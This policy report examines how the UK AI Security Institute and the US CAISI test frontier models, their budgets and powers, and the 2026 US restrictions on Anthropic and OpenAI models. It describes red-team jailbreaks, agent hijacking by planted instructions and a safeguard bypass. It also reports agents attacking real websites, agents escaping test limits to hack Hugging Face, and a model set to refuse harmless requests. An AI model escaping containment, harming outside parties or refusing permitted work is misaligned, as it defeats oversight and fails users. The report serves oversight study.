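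Hiring from the companies creates a risk of conflicts of interest, since testers may be examining the work of former colleagues or future employers. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid such a conflict. Selling a stake removes the financial conflict but not personal ties, which are hard to avoid in a field where so few people have the necessary skills.

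AISI's researchers still don't receive information about how developers train their leading models. The institute may also be short of capacity for other duties. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and would keep AISI out of jobs such as running the government's own use of AI.

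### What a test involves

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much the institute can learn from early access. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing.

The published test concentrated on cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and simulations of longer attacks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. AISI reported continued improvement on the short challenges and significant improvement on the long simulations. The difference matters because a real intruder has to link many steps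 together.

The findings came out on April 13, six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The test may have taken longer than six days, since AISI may have had the model before the announcement. It is also unclear whether AISI influenced the release. Anthropic had already restricted access when it announced the model, but AISI may have given it feedback before then.

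AISI's effect on developers is easier to see when it tests safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The New York Times report describes one test in which four experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI gives such results to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

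That is the best evidence that AISI's work changes models, although it comes from AISI. Testers also need to attack a repaired model again to show that the repair works, and a company that has already set its launch date may not leave them time to do so.

The version AISI tests may differ from the one the public uses. For a study of whether models act against their users' intentions, AISI tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 taken before its release. If the developer changes the model after taking the snapshot, the findings may not apply to the released product. In some tests, AISI also works without many of the public version's restrictions, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. This reveals more about what the model can do but less about what an ordinary user could get from it.

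### Which models AISI tests

AISI's list of posts up to October 2026 names 12 models it has tested since late 2024. Six are from Anthropic, three are from OpenAI, and three are the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The true total is higher. In early 2026, for example, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks without naming them in its summary, and it has also found safety gaps in Google's Gemini. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

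The five large American developers released 60 or more models in the first 11 months of 2026, but only four of those are among the 12: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All four were notable for their cyber abilities or for how they behaved during tests, so AISI seems to choose releases that might change its view of the risks, rather than trying to cover everything. That is a sensible way to use scarce specialists. But the public record contains little about Google's models, and less about Meta's and xAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI passed over them or tested them in private.

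Consent also affects which models AISI tests. It can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the weights. In July 2026, AISI and the American institute jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. American developers can more easily withhold their closed models, which may be more dangerous.

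Testing can also stop for reasons unrelated to consent. In July, AISI halted some of its testing after AI agents it was evaluating targeted real websites and people.

### The break in access in September 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

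On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico the request was made "because they're American companies". The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

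On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic, because the press had reported the missing Mythos 5.1 test by September 9, 32 days before the reversal. The two companies made five launches in those 32 days. AISI may have seen some of those models early, and it kept working on others, publishing a critical study of GPT-6 Astra on September 28. Still, a single request from a foreign government interrupted the early access its method depends on.

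### Would legal powers help?

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement argue that it makes companies more candid and testing faster. A developer that shows a weakness to a research partner gets help repairing it, whereas a regulator might respond with an order or a fine. AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models and let it support their safety decisions. Companies can also give AISI access to a model without waiting for a legal process. The best example is the Mythos Preview test, for which AISI got access that no other government body outside the United States had, although it had no legal power to demand it.

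Critics reply that voluntary cooperation fails when it is most needed. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praise AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

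September's events support the critics' account of the problem more than their proposed solution. A British law could require companies to give AISI early access, but it would not stop the White House from asking those companies to refuse. The committee itself notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament's main leverage is over sales in Britain. It could ban the sale of untested models there, but if a company then delayed its British launch, British businesses and hospitals would have to wait for a tool their American counterparts already had.

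Smith (2026) makes this objection in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, Smith argues, so it needs fast access to foreign models, including for cyber defence. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures are weak evidence about how much giving AISI powers would delay releases. The UK had no law on frontier models, so something else must have caused the delays there.

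Legal powers could also make AISI's tests worse, depending on how Parliament wrote them. The institute can now spend months on one model and ignore another. If the law required it to clear every launch, it would have to spread its specialists across all of them and work to deadlines. A right to demand access to any model, without a duty to test each one, would avoid this. That right would not let AISI block releases, and the committee treats access and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps. Developers might well be less candid with an institute that could compel them, but they would probably hold back less if AISI still could not stop a launch.

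### Legislation in late 2026

In March 2025, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government aimed to legislate for the most powerful AI systems, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill then in preparation. By July the emphasis had changed. When asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A hospital regulator would look at medical uses, for example. This leaves a gap before release, because nobody is using the model yet.

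Pressure for a law grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On September 4, the committee chair Chi Onwurah asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told another committee on September 23 that the full range of interventions was still under consideration.

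The minister went further on October 12, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. Narayan also urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, though existing law gave him no power to require this.

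Days later the government proposed a new clause for that bill. According to Smith, it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause would work through the bill's rules on critical suppliers, so if an energy company relied on an AI model, for instance, both the model and its developer could fall within the law. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it, on October 26.

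The clause would bring Britain much closer to compulsory testing, but through a law about essential services rather than frontier models. It might not cover a new model before any essential service has adopted it, which is when AISI most wants access.

In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still wrote that AISI had no legal power to compel companies to share models. The committee likewise found, in its report of November 18, that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It recommended targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

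## United States: voluntary testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. Like the institute, it tests frontier models with their developers' consent and cannot stop a release, but it has about a sixth of the funding. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

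CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most documents from 2026 use the name CAISI.

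NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's official mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. Under the same mandate, it is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is supposed to defend the American companies whose models it tests.

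### The agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta.

The agreements let CAISI test models before public release, assess them afterward and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. This gives a small office some access to experts it could not afford to employ.

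In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because it seems to combine tests before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or say how long each evaluation took. An evaluation might be a month's work on a whole model or a short test of one skill. If the count starts with the first agreements, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month, while the five large American developers averaged 4.3 launches a month in 2026.

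### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The public can judge CAISI's work mainly from its reports on Chinese models. The best known, published on September 30, 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

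NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
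| Jailbreaking | With a common technique for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The hijacking result is the most useful for a business choosing a model. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The choice of R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, favored the company in this comparison.

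Other results need more caution. The cost figure compares DeepSeek with only one American model. The jailbreaking test used a common technique, which developers have a strong reason to defend against, and AISI has broken an American model's safeguards with other methods. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway, as NIST (2026) noted when it released a later assessment.

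The evaluation served as a guide for buyers, since DeepSeek had already released all three models and had no obligations to CAISI. It also served a political purpose. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such studies, and Lutnick used the evaluation's release to declare that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to publish the same tests of American models too, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

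CAISI has since become faster. Its DeepSeek report came out eight months after R1, while its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026. In the 21-page report, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old.

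### Staff and budget

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ. The rest of CAISI's money came from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years.

NIST's announcements do not give CAISI's headcount. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI has 100 to 130 employees, CAISI has fewer than about 35 to 45. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent some of the strongest in Washington.

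CAISI gets extra capacity from partners. Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem under a research agreement with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale had experts write and review 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

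DualChem gives the government a test it might have struggled to build alone, but it appeared 20 months after the partnership was announced. Scale also builds testing systems for private companies, so it has a commercial interest in the industry whose models it helps the government judge.

For fiscal 2027, the president requested $27 million, of which $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would fund faster testing of frontier models, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

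Congress has been less generous so far. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and a separate appropriation would have to provide the money. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both proposals. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

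That committee sent its 2027 spending bill, *H. R. 8845* (2026), to the full House in May. The bill includes $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding community projects, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate committee has written a separate bill. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but in November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. The requested increase had apparently not come through, and the two years covered by the loan were over.

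### What would an adequate budget be?

IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. Most of either sum would pay for people. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington and almost exactly the maximum that AISI pays most of its staff. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000. It then adds 10 percent for further overhead. On top of that base, it allows 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing power. The formula is therefore:

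annual cost = number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each employee thus adds about $454,000 to the budget. Turning the formula round shows roughly how many people each proposed budget would support.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House Science Committee bill | 44 |
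| $26 million | IFP's limited CAISI | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped CAISI | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

The result for $15 million fits Transformer's comparison with AISI, though both are rough.

IFP divides the work of an equipped CAISI into four workstreams. The largest, developing tests and standards, would cost $24.6 million. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, while distributing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million. Bringing AI researchers into government, partly through hackathons and joint projects, would cost $3.5 million. The four total $52 million, and the rest of the $84 million would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

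The number of staff affects the total more than any other assumption. If each employee cost $300,000 instead of $350,000, the total would fall to $72 million. Doubling the computing budget would add less than $6 million. IFP based its staffing estimate on conversations with evaluation organizations and comparisons with bodies such as AISI, so the similarity between its $84 million and AISI's £66 million (about $89 million) is weak evidence that either figure is right.

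The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that tests will last for years, which would let the engineers who build them move on to other work, and that computing costs will stay small.

But $84 million would pay for far more than model review, including intelligence work on foreign AI projects, a system for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, and teams to negotiate international standards. Even IFP's limited version of CAISI could run its core tests for the most serious risks on new American and foreign models. For a government mainly interested in testing new models, the president's $27 million would be a reasonable start.

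### Directors and publications in 2026

CAISI spent much of 2026 without a permanent leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST.

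The White House also gained more control over the staff. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think CAISI will gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president.

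The critics can cite a precedent. In June, administration officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results inside the government. The order came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

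The pause was partial. CAISI's publications list at NIST includes reports from after June on GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3 and, jointly with AISI, a Chinese model not named in the entry's summary. The list also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

The joint report found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited that finding in an August letter to Lutnick. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan calls for these results and the DeepSeek report had included them.

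Every model assessment on the list since the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The pause therefore changed little for American models, which already had no new assessments focused on them. The pause is also hard to explain by security alone, because a report on the hacking skills of an open-weight model, which criminals can download, could help them more than a report on a restricted American model.

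Some Republicans also wanted CAISI to resume publishing its reports. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd argued that publishing the findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses against using unsafe Chinese models.

### Bills to make CAISI permanent

No statute sets out CAISI's present duties, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. A legal footing might help the center recruit specialists, who would have less reason to fear losing their jobs.

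A broader proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is still a discussion draft. It would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override many state AI laws.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, War or State. They argue that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with finding dangers in a profitable product. The Energy Department also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would not protect CAISI from the White House, which can give instructions to any of these departments.

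### Does CAISI lack money or authority?

More funding would give CAISI more time to test each model. On the assumptions used earlier for AISI, a CAISI with 33 staff could have spent about 46 person-days on each American launch in 2026, roughly a third of AISI's figure. With a budget of $10 million a year, it could have spent about 31 person-days. Any testing of Chinese models would have to come out of the same time. The $13.7 million that IFP sets aside for monitoring and testing would pay for about 39 people, who could spend roughly 160 person-days on each launch if they did no other work.

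More money would probably produce deeper tests. According to Transformer, developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, although CAISI may have reported some privately. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that even the bill's $20 million would let CAISI do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

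Yet the administration has been able to find money without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of the money they can redirect. Other programs would lose that funding, but CAISI's small budget reflects the administration's priorities as well as those of Congress.

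Money also does not explain the most important events of 2026. CAISI tested Anthropic's new models days before the Commerce Department's export controls took them offline in June, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A larger staff might have written a better evaluation, but officials could have ignored that too. A larger budget would not have kept Burns in his job or prevented the pause in publishing.

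CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, but five leading developers have agreed to provide theirs, often with safeguards removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms. OpenAI has also asked the government to strengthen CAISI. Access would become a more serious problem if a company refused to sign an agreement or withdrew from one, and a legal right to test models would guard against that.

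CAISI's more immediate weakness is that government officials can act without considering its findings, and the White House can stop it from publishing them. Congress could address this without giving CAISI power over companies. It could require officials to obtain CAISI's assessment before restricting a model, and require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each test after the model's release. A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director because of a former employer.

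The government can also use CAISI's findings when it buys AI models. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate models during procurement. A developer that would otherwise ignore a voluntary recommendation might take it more seriously if a federal contract depended on it.

Giving CAISI power over releases would be riskier before the funding arrives, because $10 million might allow 31 person-days per launch, which would force the center to choose between hasty reviews and long delays.

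## United States: the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

In June 2026, the Trump administration took two Anthropic models out of use for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to customers officials had cleared. No law required either company to get its models approved. In Executive Order 14409, signed earlier that month, President Trump had asked developers to submit their most capable models for testing but stated that the order created no licensing requirement.

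### How the executive order works

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 and withheld from the public because of its hacking capabilities. Officials argued for weeks over how strict a testing program should be. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the version he signed on June 2 "scaled-back", but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical.

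The text in the Federal Register sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability and a threshold for covered frontier models.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
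4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
5. The model then goes to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a month before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a two-day review would comply.

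The test covers only cyber ability, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was only modestly capable at hacking.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them, but there is less reason to hide the procedure, including how a developer can contest a result.

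Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. But another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model under export law without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the 30 days may be too short to identify the risks and that developers may decline to take part. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for building the test unclear. The NSA and its partner agencies had 60 days to develop the test and the framework for using it, but the first dispute came after ten days.

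### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AISI and private organizations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

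After the launch, researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Officials telephoned Anthropic on June 12. A senior official told Fox Business that the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

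The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

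The legal basis was an unusual use of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce to one company that it needs an export license. The department had often used such letters for semiconductor sales to China, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps: treating an AI model itself as a controlled item and treating remote access to the model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

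On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

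### How dangerous was the bypass?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone who learned the workaround could have used Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic's account is much milder. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

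Comparing Fable 5 with models already on sale is right, because withdrawing it protects nobody if a criminal can get the same help from one of them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but outsiders with Amazon's report can easily check the claim, and the government has not published a competing test.

Anthropic had also set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user who gets past the safeguards may reach only material that Anthropic blocked out of caution. The company says this is the case with the Amazon technique. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more ordinary coding requests.

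A deeper problem was that nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model's safeguards were likely to be perfect, so somebody was bound to find a gap. The company is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far beyond existing tools does it take an attacker?
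- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official worried about how fast the technique could spread might judge it more severely than one who looked at the capabilities it unlocked. A shared scale would let the two sides discuss that disagreement before a launch, though it would not settle it.

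### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently played a smaller part. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

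CAISI played a minor role. It tested the model, apparently only days before the withdrawal, but the tests had little influence on the outcome. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but his technical meetings with Anthropic took place the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision did not come from a phone call and that it rested on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

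The two accounts can both be true if CAISI assessed the model and senior officials then drew their own conclusions. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on June 12, the officials who acted that day either did not know of it or disagreed. Only CAISI's assessment could resolve this, but the administration had told the center in June to pause its public reports.

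Using an is-informed letter also removed a check. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need their formal approval. The government could therefore restrict a model used by hundreds of millions of people with less consultation than it gives an ordinary license application.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

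OpenAI had been showing its next models to officials since before the action against Anthropic. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked the company to restrict its next model's release. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

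OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the next day in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and released them to about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government had published no criteria for clearing a customer.

In its own tests, OpenAI had found that Sol could spot flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete one by itself. This put it below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that this kind of government process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks. But it also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that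 benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model.

The approval came on July 7, according to a source who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Fortune, 2026). If those changes improved the safeguards, the review was more than a formality.

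A 13-day delay is long in this market, though short by government standards. It would have taken up more than a quarter of the 49-day life of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it may have set OpenAI back by less than 13 days, since the company planned about two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wider launch.

### How much testing the dates allowed

The government has not disclosed how many people tested these models. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 11 CAISI staff could have worked on new models. The table shows the most work they could have done in each period, excluding weekends and federal holidays, if they worked on nothing else.

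| Period | Calendar days | Working days | Maximum person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's launch to the export controls (June 9–12) | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Export controls to their removal (June 12–30) | 18 | 11 | 121 |
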